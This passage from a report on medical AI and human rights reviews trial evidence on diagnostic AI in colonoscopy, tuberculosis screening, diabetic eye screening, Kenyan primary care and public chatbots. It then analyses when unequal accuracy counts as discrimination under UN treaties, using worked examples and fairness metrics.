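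These results came from controlled simulations using written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and recorded the findings in clear medical language. A real patient may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it, and the test result that would settle the diagnosis may not arrive until the following week. A generalist also spends most of the day on common complaints, for which a system that excels at rare diseases might order unnecessary tests. AI's performance on these cases suggests that it could improve diagnosis, perhaps greatly. But an assessor could not yet record a positive contribution to the right to health, because the simulations do not show that any patient has received a better diagnosis.

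### Do doctors lose their own skill?

Doctors who get used to AI may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a specialist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box around possible growths on the screen. In randomized trials, these systems raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, in one trial from 40.4% to 54.8%.

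*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 doctors, who found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. All of the doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior".

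The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because it was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for, and something else may have changed at the centres during those six months. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

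A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, not significantly different from the first figure.

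The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, but their study was small and had no comparison group, so it does not rule out a modest lasting effect.

The Norwegian results also suggest that AI helps less where doctors are already skilled. The tool did not measurably improve quality for the experienced doctors, so a hospital might do better giving it to trainees first. Even when AI increases detection, the health benefit is uncertain, for much the same reason as in breast screening. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review from July 2026, notes that nobody knows whether finding more tiny polyps reduces deaths from bowel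 cancer. It also reports that doctors using AI remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless.

If the Polish finding is correct, patients whom doctors examine without AI would get worse care than before the hospital bought the tool, with adenomas found in six fewer patients out of every hundred. Doctors also need to work without AI when the software fails. In MASAI it failed for 342 women, and radiologists then read their mammograms in the usual way, which works only as long as radiologists can still read them well without AI.

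A loss of skill would also distort the baseline. Suppose a hospital using AI finds adenomas in 30% of patients. The tool seems to add 7.6 percentage points compared with the 22.4% its doctors now achieve without it, but it adds only 1.6 compared with the 28.4% they achieved before they used it. A hospital should therefore record how well its doctors perform before it introduces AI, and test them without it periodically afterwards.

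## Does AI bring diagnosis to people who had no access to it?

The Swedish screening programme and the Polish endoscopy centres already had specialists, so software could only supplement their work. Many places have no specialists, and the alternative to AI there is often no diagnosis. Wider access to diagnosis there would count in AI's favour under both the right to health and the right to science.

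It is harder to demonstrate than accuracy, because researchers need a comparison group without the tool and have to follow patients through to treatment.

### Tuberculosis

About one in four cases of tuberculosis goes undiagnosed or unreported, according to Swiss TPH's *AI-powered X-ray screening proves to be an effective and economical tool* (2026). A chest X-ray can often reveal the disease before the person feels ill, as Min, Halton and colleagues point out in *Scanned* (2025), but radiologists to interpret it are scarce in many of the worst-affected areas. Computer-aided detection software scores each X-ray for the likelihood of tuberculosis. People whose X-rays score above a cut-off get a confirmatory test, usually Xpert, a molecular test of sputum that is accurate but expensive.

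In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that programmes may use software for the computer-aided detection of tuberculosis (TB) "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over, in populations where it already recommends screening. The recommendation was conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. WHO (2025) has kept the same wording. WHO analysed three products for the original recommendation and had approved six by June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). In September, WHO (2026) announced that it was extending prequalification, its quality assessment of products that health programmes buy, to TB screening technologies. The assessment is still a pilot for this software, according to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*.

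WHO based its original recommendation on how accurately the software reads X-rays. *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Malawi that looked at what happens to patients. The researchers randomly assigned 1,462 adults at a clinic in Blantyre to three groups. The first received the clinic's usual care, the second was also offered an HIV test, and the third was offered both an HIV test and an X-ray that software read on the spot.

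| | Usual care | HIV test | HIV test and X-ray read by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started tuberculosis treatment within 56 days | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Median wait for treatment | 11 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| Started treatment the same day | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Still had undiagnosed tuberculosis at day 56 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Extra cost per person | – | $3.58 | $19.92 |

In the X-ray group, the initial sputum tests confirmed tuberculosis in 12 people, and all 12 started treatment. The clinic could treat them on site, so this study is one of the few that follow patients from the software's score to the start of treatment.

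Very few patients started treatment, though. MacPherson and colleagues had expected about 17% to do so, but no more than 3% did in any group. Patients in the X-ray group started treatment significantly sooner than those in usual care, but the difference in how many started could be due to chance. The software also flagged 68% of the X-rays, so it avoided only about a third of the sputum tests.

Cost is a more serious problem for a poor state. MacPherson and colleagues estimated that the package with the X-ray had no chance of being cost-effective at a threshold of $1,200 per year of healthy life gained, three times Malawi's annual income per person. HIV testing alone had an 84% chance. A ministry with a duty to use its limited resources well could reasonably have paid for the HIV tests first. The result might be different today, with cheaper software and a longer follow-up.

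The patients in Blantyre had already reached a clinic. Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*, took X-ray machines to 182 villages in Lesotho and three neighbourhoods in South Africa. They X-rayed 20,023 adults, fewer than 8% of whom reported any of the main symptoms. The trial compared two ways of using the software's scores. In one, everyone who scored above a cut-off had an Xpert test. In the other, people with middling scores first had a cheaper blood test, and only those with signs of inflammation then had the Xpert test.

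Between them, the two methods found 73 people with tuberculosis who had complete data. The software alone found 69 of them, at $5,454 per case, and the software with the blood test found 60, at $7,486 per case. Adding the blood test therefore found fewer cases without saving money. People with low scores did not normally have an Xpert test, so 69 out of 73 is not the software's sensitivity. Testing everyone with Xpert would have found more cases, but each would have cost more.

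The campaign clearly reached people whom a service that waits for patients to come in would probably have missed for some time. It is less clear how much of this was due to AI, because the campaign also needed portable machines, staff to visit households and a supply of Xpert tests, and the trial had no comparison group whose X-rays a radiologist read remotely. The teams referred people who tested positive to the nearest clinic, but the $5,454 is a cost per case detected, regardless of whether the patient reached the clinic or was cured.

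Médecins Sans Frontières screened 14,739 people in Manila's Tondo district and found 633 cases of tuberculosis. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how the project chose the software's cut-off score for referring people for a sputum test. Staff first set it at 25 out of 100, which produced the same 35% referral rate as the on-site radiologists. When referrals rose above 35%, staff raised the cut-off to 28, and eight months later to 32. Referrals then fell below 25%, and the share of people found to have tuberculosis dropped from 4.9% to 4.2%. If the disease was equally common in both periods, the higher cut-off missed about seven more cases per 1,000 people screened.

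That may have been the right decision for a project with a limited number of tests, but it means laboratory capacity partly determined the screening's sensitivity. The project also had radiologists before it had software, so AI replaced specialists there, at least at first.

### Diabetic eye disease

Early treatment can often prevent blindness from diabetic eye disease, but many patients skip their regular examinations because these require a separate visit to an eye doctor. With an autonomous system, most patients do not need that visit. Staff at the diabetes clinic photograph the retina, and the software gives a result within minutes without a doctor looking at the image.

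*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 164 Americans aged 8 to 21. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an eye examination. The comparison group got a referral to an eye doctor and a talk about why it mattered, and 18 of those 82 patients completed an examination within six months. This is the clearest evidence that AI can get more people examined, although one of the researchers was affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, a company that makes autonomous eye-screening software.

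The software flagged 25 of the 81 patients, and 16 of those 25 (64%) went on to see an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues compare this rate with the 22% in the comparison group, but the first is the share of patients who acted on an abnormal result and the second is the share who went for a routine check. About as many patients saw an eye doctor in the AI group (16) as in the comparison group (18). Those in the AI group had a specific reason to go, whereas none of the 18 in the comparison group turned out to have the disease.

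A specialist who reviewed the photographs put the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 10 of the 25 children it flagged had the disease and about 15 were false alarms. A false alarm means an unnecessary appointment for a child in Baltimore, but in a country with only a few eye doctors, the same rate of false alarms could fill their clinics with healthy people.

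The patients also already had access to health care. All of them attended a specialist diabetes centre, and 79% had had an eye examination at some time. The 35 who had never had one were more often Black, poor and on public insurance, so the tool may help most where access is worst, but the trial was too small to prove it. *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* records a larger comparison, mentioned by Wolf, in which screening among young patients rose from 49% to 95% with autonomous AI.

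Evidence from poorer countries is more mixed. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review, describes a trial in Rwanda in which software screened 827 people with diabetes and flagged a third for referral. Researchers randomly assigned these patients to get either the software's result immediately or a result later, after a person had graded the images. Of those who got an immediate result, 51.5% went to the referral clinic, compared with 39.6% of the others. Immediate results raised attendance, but almost half of the patients who got them still did not go.

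An AI system that is accurate in the laboratory can work less well in ordinary clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), an earlier field study by Emma Beede and colleagues at Google, describes how nurses used an eye-screening system at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system had been very accurate in the laboratory, where researchers had better images. In the clinics, it rejected about a fifth of the 1,838 images it received, often because the nurses had taken them in poor light. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even if a human reader could have made out the retina well enough. Slow internet connections delayed results, and at one clinic an outage halved the number of people screened that day.

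### A second opinion in Nairobi

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most primary care in Kenya. They see patients of all ages with every kind of complaint, often without a doctor to consult. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. A green light means no concern, yellow means there is advice the officer may read, and red means there is a warning the officer must read before continuing.

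*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed notes from the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. The tool would have to check about 18 visits to prevent one diagnostic error. But when staff called patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Employees of Penda and OpenAI ran the study. The physicians also judged care from written notes, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can make their care look better than it is.

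A randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics then measured patients' health directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of treatment failures within 14 days, such as deaths and symptoms that had not gone away. There were 102 among 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 in the other (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more.

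NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes this as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. That is a little misleading, because the decrease appears only in the adjusted odds, and the AI group had slightly more failures. One of the researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, because failures are so rare in primary care.

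Expert reviewers again preferred the notes officers wrote with AI, including the diagnoses. Yet officers with the tool did not diagnose more high blood pressure in adults or more malnutrition in children. The reviewers also checked 1,000 red warnings and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The model cost four cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so the tool may pay for itself if it is cheap to install and maintain.

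None of this shows that AI widened access. The patients had all reached an urban private clinic already. A typical consultation took 11 minutes with or without the tool, so using it did not free officers to see more people. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University told NPR that later versions might do so, for example by drafting the officers' notes.

The tool arguably still counts as a form of access. According to Agweyu and colleagues, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. These people lacked a good enough diagnosis. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a defect that she would otherwise have missed. In the Committee's terms,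 the alert improved quality at a clinic that was already accessible, but it was also the boy's only route to a specialist.

### Chatbots for the public

A chatbot could in principle help people who cannot reach even a clinical officer, but the main randomized evidence is discouraging. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an Oxford-led study, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Participants used one of three language models or whatever sources they would normally use at home.

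When the researchers gave the models the full description, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and chose the right course of action in fewer than 45%. They did no better than people without a chatbot. Some left out important details, and some ignored the model's correct suggestions.

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concludes that patients should not currently use public language models for diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care. He stresses that doctors are trained to work out a diagnosis from incomplete information. His advice is sensible in San Francisco, where he works, but less helpful to someone whose nearest doctor is a day's journey away, because her alternatives may be a neighbour's opinion or nothing. The trial is partly relevant to her because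 its comparison group also had no doctor, but that group had fast internet and plenty of health information in their own language.

The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and current ones have much more medical knowledge. That alone may not help, because the older models could already name the right condition when given the facts. A model might do much better if its questions were better and it checked that the user had understood the answer. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models and consumer health products to find out, preferably with people who are actually ill and live far from a clinic. They would also have to follow participants to see whether they got care, which the Oxford trial could not do because its illnesses were imaginary.

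### What gets in the way

In all four uses the software produces a result quickly, and most of the difficulties come before or after it.

Referral is the most common weak point. Before autonomous systems, clinics often sent retinal photographs to a distant specialist, and Wolf and colleagues report that only 5% to 30% of patients with signs of disease then went for follow-up care. More patients go when they are told the result on the spot, but they still have to travel. In Thailand, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral would have meant a hospital trip that was hard for them to make. The clinic in Blantyre avoided this problem by keeping the X-ray, the test and the medicines in one place. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, also treats the capacity for confirmatory testing as one factor in whether such programmes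 are worthwhile.

Some designs depend on an internet connection more than others. In Malawi the software ran on a computer at the clinic, so it could read an X-ray offline. AI Consult works through medical records stored online and cannot be used when the connection fails. Both need electricity, as does the X-ray machine. Reither and colleagues had to reset their cut-offs at the start of the trial because the scores depended heavily on which X-ray machine took the picture. A ministry that buys a different machine may therefore need to recalibrate software that had been working well. Staff on the Manila project told Carnimeo, in interviews for *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, that the software eased their workload but that they wanted more training and technical support.

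Language is a small obstacle for a tool that reads images, though somebody still has to explain the result. Language is also less of a problem for AI Consult, because patients never see the tool and the officer can talk to them in any language they share. A chatbot depends on language completely, and a user who describes her symptoms in a second language will probably leave out even more than the participants in the Oxford trial did.

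In July 2026 the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) and Unitaid, an international health agency, announced agreements with DeepTek and Delft Imaging that reduce the annual cost of their tuberculosis software by up to 65%. According to CHAI (2026), programmes will pay a single yearly fee for each X-ray machine, however many people they screen, so the software cost per person falls as they screen more. EATG's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026) adds that the prices are open to public and not-for-profit buyers in 138 countries. The agreements do not reduce the cost of X-ray machines, sputum tests or staff.

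Outside donors paid for much of this work. The Gates Foundation funded the randomized trial at Penda, a European partnership funded the one in Lesotho and South Africa, and Médecins Sans Frontières ran the screening in Manila. If a donor leaves, the ministry has to take over the cost or close a service that people have come to rely on, and the Committee could regard closure as a backward step. WHO's *Amid challenges, countries increase domestic investment to protect progress against tuberculosis* (2026) reports rising domestic spending on tuberculosis, a sign that governments may be paying more themselves.

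Dependence on foreign suppliers is harder to avoid. Penda can switch its tool from GPT-4o to another model, which protects it if one company raises its prices, but it did not train a model of its own. *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South?* (Zhuang, 2025), a review of 24 studies, found that start-ups in emerging economies face barriers to working with global AI companies. The review also concludes that tools trained on data from rich countries need recalibrating to work well elsewhere, and a ministry can do this only if it has local data and people who know how to use that data.

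### Shown or assumed?

Only the trials in Malawi and the United States randomly assigned patients to care with or without an AI tool and counted how many completed an examination or started treatment. The American result is clear, and the Malawian one is encouraging, though only 28 people in the whole trial started tuberculosis treatment. The evidence is weakest for people with the least access to care, because both trials recruited people already at a clinic, and the projects that went out to find people in Lesotho, South Africa and Manila had no comparison group without AI.

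Elsewhere, wider access is mostly an expectation. CHAI's announcement presents cheaper software as "unlocking" detection in communities without radiologists. That is a reasonable hope, but a lower price does not show that anyone there has had an X-ray. PATH's *Diagnosing TB earlier with AI-enabled X-rays* credits a portable machine at a hospital in western Kenya with bringing screening to more patients. This may well be true, but confirming it would require a baseline and a count of the patients treated.

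In *AI, tech, and health*, Marwala and Khosla of the United Nations University tell the story of Delphina, a farm worker with HIV in rural South Africa. She suspects that her fever is caused by tuberculosis but has not been able to get a test. They hope that AI can extend care to people like her, but acknowledge that many of the problems can be solved without it. A van with an X-ray machine and detection software could probably show within the hour whether Delphina needed a sputum test. She would still need treatment from a clinic where, by their account, the queues are long, staff cannot find her records and the doctor is often away.

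## When does unequal accuracy count as discrimination?

A tool can bring diagnosis to people who had none and still work better for some of them than for others. The Council of Europe's *Non-Discrimination and Equitable Access to Health Care* warns that software trained mainly on some populations may misdiagnose women, ethnic minorities, older people or people with disabilities, or underestimate how ill they are. Whether such a difference is unlawful depends on who is worse off, the state's reasons for accepting the difference, and what the state could have done about it.

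### The ban on discrimination

Article 2 of the UDHR entitles everyone to the declaration's rights without distinction of any kind, and Article 7 adds equality before the law and equal protection against discrimination. Article 2(2) of the Covenant obliges the parties to that treaty to guarantee that people can exercise its rights without discrimination on grounds such as race, colour, sex, language, property, birth or "other status". Article 2(2) applies only together with another right in the Covenant, which for a diagnostic tool would be the right to health or the right to science.

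Under CESCR's *General comment No. 20* (2009), the main guide to this article, discrimination includes any difference in treatment, based directly or indirectly on a prohibited ground, that has "the intention or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of a right.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a prohibited ground, for example if a clinic refused to scan Roma patients. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or practice looks neutral but disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. The Committee's example is a school that requires a birth certificate, which some ethnic minorities do not have. Using the same cut-off score for every patient could have a similar effect if the software gives ill people from one group lower scores. Systemic discrimination is the wider pattern of laws, policies, practices and attitudes that keeps a group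 at a disadvantage. For instance, if the hospitals that serve a minority have never had the money to store digital scans, developers will have few of that minority's scans to train on.

The Committee counts disability, age, nationality, health status, place of residence, poverty, sexual orientation and gender identity as "other status". It leaves the list open, mainly for groups with a history of marginalisation. Not every group of patients qualifies. People with unusually shaped retinas might get worse results from an eye-screening tool, but they would struggle to show that retinal shape is a ground comparable to race or sex.

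Even a difference based on a prohibited ground is lawful if the state has a reasonable and objective justification. The aim must be legitimate and compatible with the Covenant, and the means must be proportionate to it. The state can cite a lack of money only if it has made every effort, as a matter of priority, to use all its resources against the discrimination.

The Committee also requires substantive equality, which means that disadvantaged groups can enjoy their rights in practice as well as in law. States may, and sometimes must, take special measures to help these groups. The measures must be proportionate and normally end once equality is secure, although a few, such as interpreters for linguistic minorities, can be permanent.

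### Why the duty is immediate

States promised to realize the Covenant's rights "progressively" in Article 2(1), but to "guarantee" non-discrimination in Article 2(2). One practical reason for the difference is that a poor country may be unable to buy enough X-ray machines for everyone, but it can share out the ones it has without favouring one ethnic group. If the ban on discrimination were also progressive, a government could serve its supporters first and justify this by promising to serve everyone else later.

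Equal treatment can require retesting and retraining a tool for a minority, which costs money and may take a year. States' immediate duty, according to the Committee, is to adopt the necessary measures, so a ministry does not break the Covenant merely because a gap still exists the day after it was discovered. But the ministry must start work on the gap at once, and it cannot postpone that work until it has paid for everything else.

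### Rules on health and on AI

In General Comment 25, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights asks states to make companies prevent discrimination "at both the input and output levels" of AI systems, but does not define these levels. The input presumably includes the training data and the facts about each patient that the software uses, and the output is the software's results for different groups.

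An assessor needs to check both the training data and the tool's test results. A training set with the right share of minority patients can still produce a tool that works badly for them, for example if the disease looks different on darker skin. Test results can also mislead. Suppose doctors have long overlooked a disease in minority women and recorded them as healthy. Software trained on those records will learn to miss it too, and a test against the same records will count its mistakes as correct answers. Only an independent test, such as a biopsy or a blood sample, would reveal the problem. Raso and colleagues similarly point out that a system can be accurate and still unfair, because accurate data can reflect old injustices.

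Several other treaties apply the ban on discrimination to health. Article 5 of the *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965) guarantees equality in the enjoyment of "public health, medical care, social security and social services". The United States has not ratified the Covenant, but it has ratified this convention, with a reservation that limits its duties to regulate private conduct.

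In August 2024, the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD), which monitors the international convention against racial discrimination, adopted General Recommendation 37 on health (*Recommandation générale no 37*, 2024). CERD accepts that new technologies can improve care, but warns that machine learning in electronic medical records can perpetuate racial discrimination. It adds that health workers cannot correct for an algorithm's faults if they cannot see how it works, and it tells states not to base health policy on racially biased data or algorithms. In a report to the UN Human Rights Council that year, the UN special rapporteur on racism traced discrimination by AI to poor data, faulty design, deliberate misuse and a lack of accountability.

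CERD is stricter than the Committee in some respects. It prohibits backward steps, which the Committee only presumes to be unlawful, and it wants measures against racism to take priority over competing interests. But it accepts that some disparities can be justified. Stavrinaki (2024), the CERD member who led work on the text, describes the text as directed at laws, policies and practices with an "unjustifiable disparate impact". In CERD's view, a racial distinction that deprives people of the right to health altogether can never be justified. A tool that works less well for one group would seldom have that effect.

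The UN's 1979 convention on women's rights, known as CEDAW, requires states in its Article 12 to end discrimination in health care so that women and men have equal access. Article 25 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) comes closest to a rule on accuracy, because it entitles people with disabilities to free or affordable care of the same range, quality and standard as other people get. A tool that could not read the chest X-rays of patients with curved spines would be hard to reconcile with this article, unless those patients could get an equally good diagnosis another way.

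### The district example, split by group

Suppose that in the hypothetical district where an AI tool replaced specialists, 8,000 of the 10,000 people belong to an ethnic majority and 2,000 to a minority, and 2% of each group are ill. The specialists examined 30% of each group with a sensitivity of 90%, so they found 27% of the cases in each. The tool reaches 90% of each group with an average sensitivity of 85%, but its sensitivity is 90% for the majority and only 65% for the minority.

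| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 160 | 40 |
| Found by the specialists | 43 (27%) | 11 (27%) |
| Found with the AI tool | 130 (81%) | 23 (58.5%) |
| Tested with the tool but wrongly reassured | 14 | 13 |
| Not reached by the tool | 16 | 4 |

The detection rate has tripled for the majority and more than doubled for the minority. The two rates used to be equal, but they now differ by 22.5 percentage points. The minority makes up a fifth of the district but almost half of the ill people who are wrongly told they are well.

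Some ill people in the minority are also less likely to be diagnosed now that the tool has replaced the specialists. The specialists used to examine 12 of the 40 ill people in the minority and detected the illness in about 11. The tool detects it in about 8 of the same 12, a loss of about three diagnoses. This loss falls entirely on the minority, because the tool is as sensitive for the majority as the specialists were.

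### Applying the test

The minority is at a disadvantage even though it has gained. The ban on discrimination protects people's enjoyment of rights "on an equal footing", so an assessor should compare the minority with the majority now, rather than with the minority last year. The assessor should also check whether the gap could be due to chance. With only 36 ill minority patients tested, a 25-point difference in sensitivity would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but a 10-point difference easily could.

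The disadvantage must also be linked to a prohibited ground, which is clear when the group is an ethnic minority. The link would be less obvious if the tool worked badly only on old phones, though it might exist if most owners of those phones were poor. Grounds can also combine. The tool's sensitivity of 65% for the minority might be an average of 75% for men and 55% for women. If sensitivity were 90% for majority patients of both sexes, an assessor who compared all the men in the district with all the women would find 87% and 83%. That small gap would hide the fact that the tool misses nearly half of the ill minority women it tests.

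Finding more disease is a legitimate aim, so to show proportionality the ministry has to explain why it could not pursue this aim with a smaller gap in accuracy. When only the authorities or another respondent, such as a company, knows the relevant facts, the Committee places the burden of proof on that party. A patient's complaint should therefore not fail merely because the developer keeps its accuracy figures for each group secret.

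Whether unequal accuracy counts as discrimination depends largely on the trade-offs involved in reducing the gap. The developer could retrain the tool on more scans from minority patients, but this takes time. In the meantime, the ministry could lower the score at which the tool flags minority patients. If this raised sensitivity from 65% to 80% and reduced specificity from 90% to 80%, the tool would find about five more ill people and wrongly flag about 176 more healthy ones.

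It would be better to send the specialists to the people for whom the tool works worst. The specialists can examine 3,000 people a year, so they could see the 1,800 minority patients whom the tool now tests and have 1,200 appointments left. They would find 32 of the 40 ill people in the minority, or 81%, which would close the gap because the tool finds the same share in the majority. The district would find 162 cases in total, compared with 156 if the specialists kept their present patients. The ministry would pay the specialists either way, so the change would cost little extra beyond travel.

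The Committee has not yet applied its test to a case like this. On these facts, a ministry would probably comply with Article 2(2) if it tested the tool on each group before buying it, sent specialists to the minority, and set a budget and a date for a better version. It would probably breach the article if it never tested the tool, or if it knew of the gap in accuracy, dismissed the specialists to save money and left the tool unchanged.

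### Levelling up or levelling down

Withdrawing the tool would restore equality at once. The specialists would again find 27% of cases in both groups, and 99 more people would go undiagnosed, about 13 of them from the minority. This is levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. Levelling up would mean raising detection in the minority towards 81%.

General Comment 20 has no explicit rule against levelling down, but the Covenant as a whole counts strongly against it. Article 2(2) applies together with the right to health, which still obliges the state to improve detection. Withdrawing a service that works is a backward step that the state would have to justify. Special measures are also supposed to redress a group's disadvantage, and missing a majority patient's diagnosis does not help a minority patient whose disease is undiagnosed.

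The answer would be different if the tool made the minority worse off than before. With a sensitivity of 25%, it would find only 22.5% of their cases, fewer than the specialists did. The ministry should then stop using the tool for the minority and bring back their specialists, but it would have no reason to withdraw the tool from the majority.

Levelling down can help a minority when treatment is scarce. The district has medicine for only 100 people. If clinics treat confirmed cases in random order, about 15 courses go to minority patients, although they make up 20% of the people who are ill. If the tool missed as large a share of cases in the majority as it does in the minority, that figure would rise to 20, because fewer majority patients would be competing for the medicine. But 36 more ill people in the majority would go undiagnosed. The ministry could get the same result for the minority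 by reserving 20 courses for them while it buys more medicine.

### Three measures that cannot all be equal

Equal accuracy can mean at least three things. The tool could find the same share of ill people in each group (equal sensitivity). It could wrongly flag the same share of healthy people in each group (equal false-alarm rates). Or a flag could be equally likely to be right in each group (equal predictive value). When one group has more disease than the other, a tool that makes mistakes generally cannot achieve all three.

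Suppose a tool tests 100 people in each of two groups. In group A, 50 are ill, and in group B, 10 are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Healthy people flagged | 5 of 50 | 9 of 90 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Predictive value | 40 of 45 (89%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

The two groups have equal sensitivity and false-alarm rates, but a flag is right 89% of the time in group A and wrong more than half the time in group B. To raise group B's predictive value to 89% while still flagging the same 8 ill people, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 9 to 1. The false-alarm rate would then be about 1% in group B and 10% in group A. With 9 false alarms, reaching 89% would require correctly flagging 72 ill people, but group B has only 10.

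If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of people who are ill, the predictive value is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If two groups have the same *s* and *f* but a different *p*, their predictive values must differ, unless the tool raises no false alarms. In the district example, the tool is worse for the minority, and the ministry could not blame the gap on different rates of illness, because 2% of each group is ill.

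No legal rule settles which of the three measures should be equal, but the principle of substantive equality generally favours equal sensitivity in screening for a serious, treatable disease. A patient enjoys the right to health more fully if her illness is found in time, and a missed diagnosis usually harms her more than a false alarm. Equal false-alarm rates matter more when the follow-up test is dangerous or the diagnosis carries a heavy stigma. Predictive value matters most to the doctor deciding how to respond to a flag. She can allow for a difference between groups if she knows about it, so the developer should publish the predictive value for each group.

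Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* that research on fairness should pay less attention to the formal properties of models and more to who is harmed, how, and what would reduce the harm. They cite a survey of 146 papers on bias in language software that found little discussion of why the bias was harmful or to whom. Starting from the consequences for patients helps an assessor decide which errors matter most in a particular disease, but it does not remove the conflict, because people in different groups may suffer from different errors. Prabhakaran and colleagues also concede that the language of rights may not capture everything that matters about distributive justice.

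Equal sensitivity can also leave a large inequality in place. In the example with two groups of 100, the tool misses 10 ill people in group A and 2 in group B. One could argue that substantive equality calls for a more sensitive test in group A, especially if past discrimination contributed to its members' illness. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) points out that racial discrimination affects people's exposure and vulnerability to disease. CERD wants states to address the causes of death and illness that disproportionately affect the groups it protects, which supports this argument. But neither committee specifies how large a gap a state may tolerate, or how many additional false alarms are acceptable for each additional case found.

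### Equal accuracy with unequal access

A tool that is equally accurate for both groups can still find a much smaller share of the ill people in the minority. Suppose the tool's sensitivity in the district were 85% for both groups, but it reached 95% of the majority and only 70% of the minority because fewer minority villages had a clinic. It would find 129 of the 160 ill people in the majority and 24 of the 40 in the minority. These figures are almost the same as those for the tool with unequal accuracy, yet an audit of accuracy alone would not detect the disparity.

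Under Article 2(2), it makes no difference whether patients go undiagnosed because the software misread their scans or because nobody scanned them. The best measure for both problems is the share of all ill people in each group, tested or not, whom the service finds. In General Comment 20, the Committee says that good health facilities should be evenly distributed between regions and that information about public services should be available in minority languages as far as possible. CERD accepts that telemedicine can make access more equal if it does not deepen the digital divide.

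The remedies differ, however. Retraining the software would do nothing for villages without a clinic, which need a travelling nurse with the equipment, or money for transport. The Council of Europe adds that badly designed applications may exclude older people and people with disabilities. The Committee treats refusing them reasonable accommodation as discrimination in itself. Reasonable accommodation means an adjustment that a person needs and that does not impose a disproportionate burden, such as having a nurse enter the answers for a blind patient who cannot use the touchscreen.

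### Race and sex as inputs

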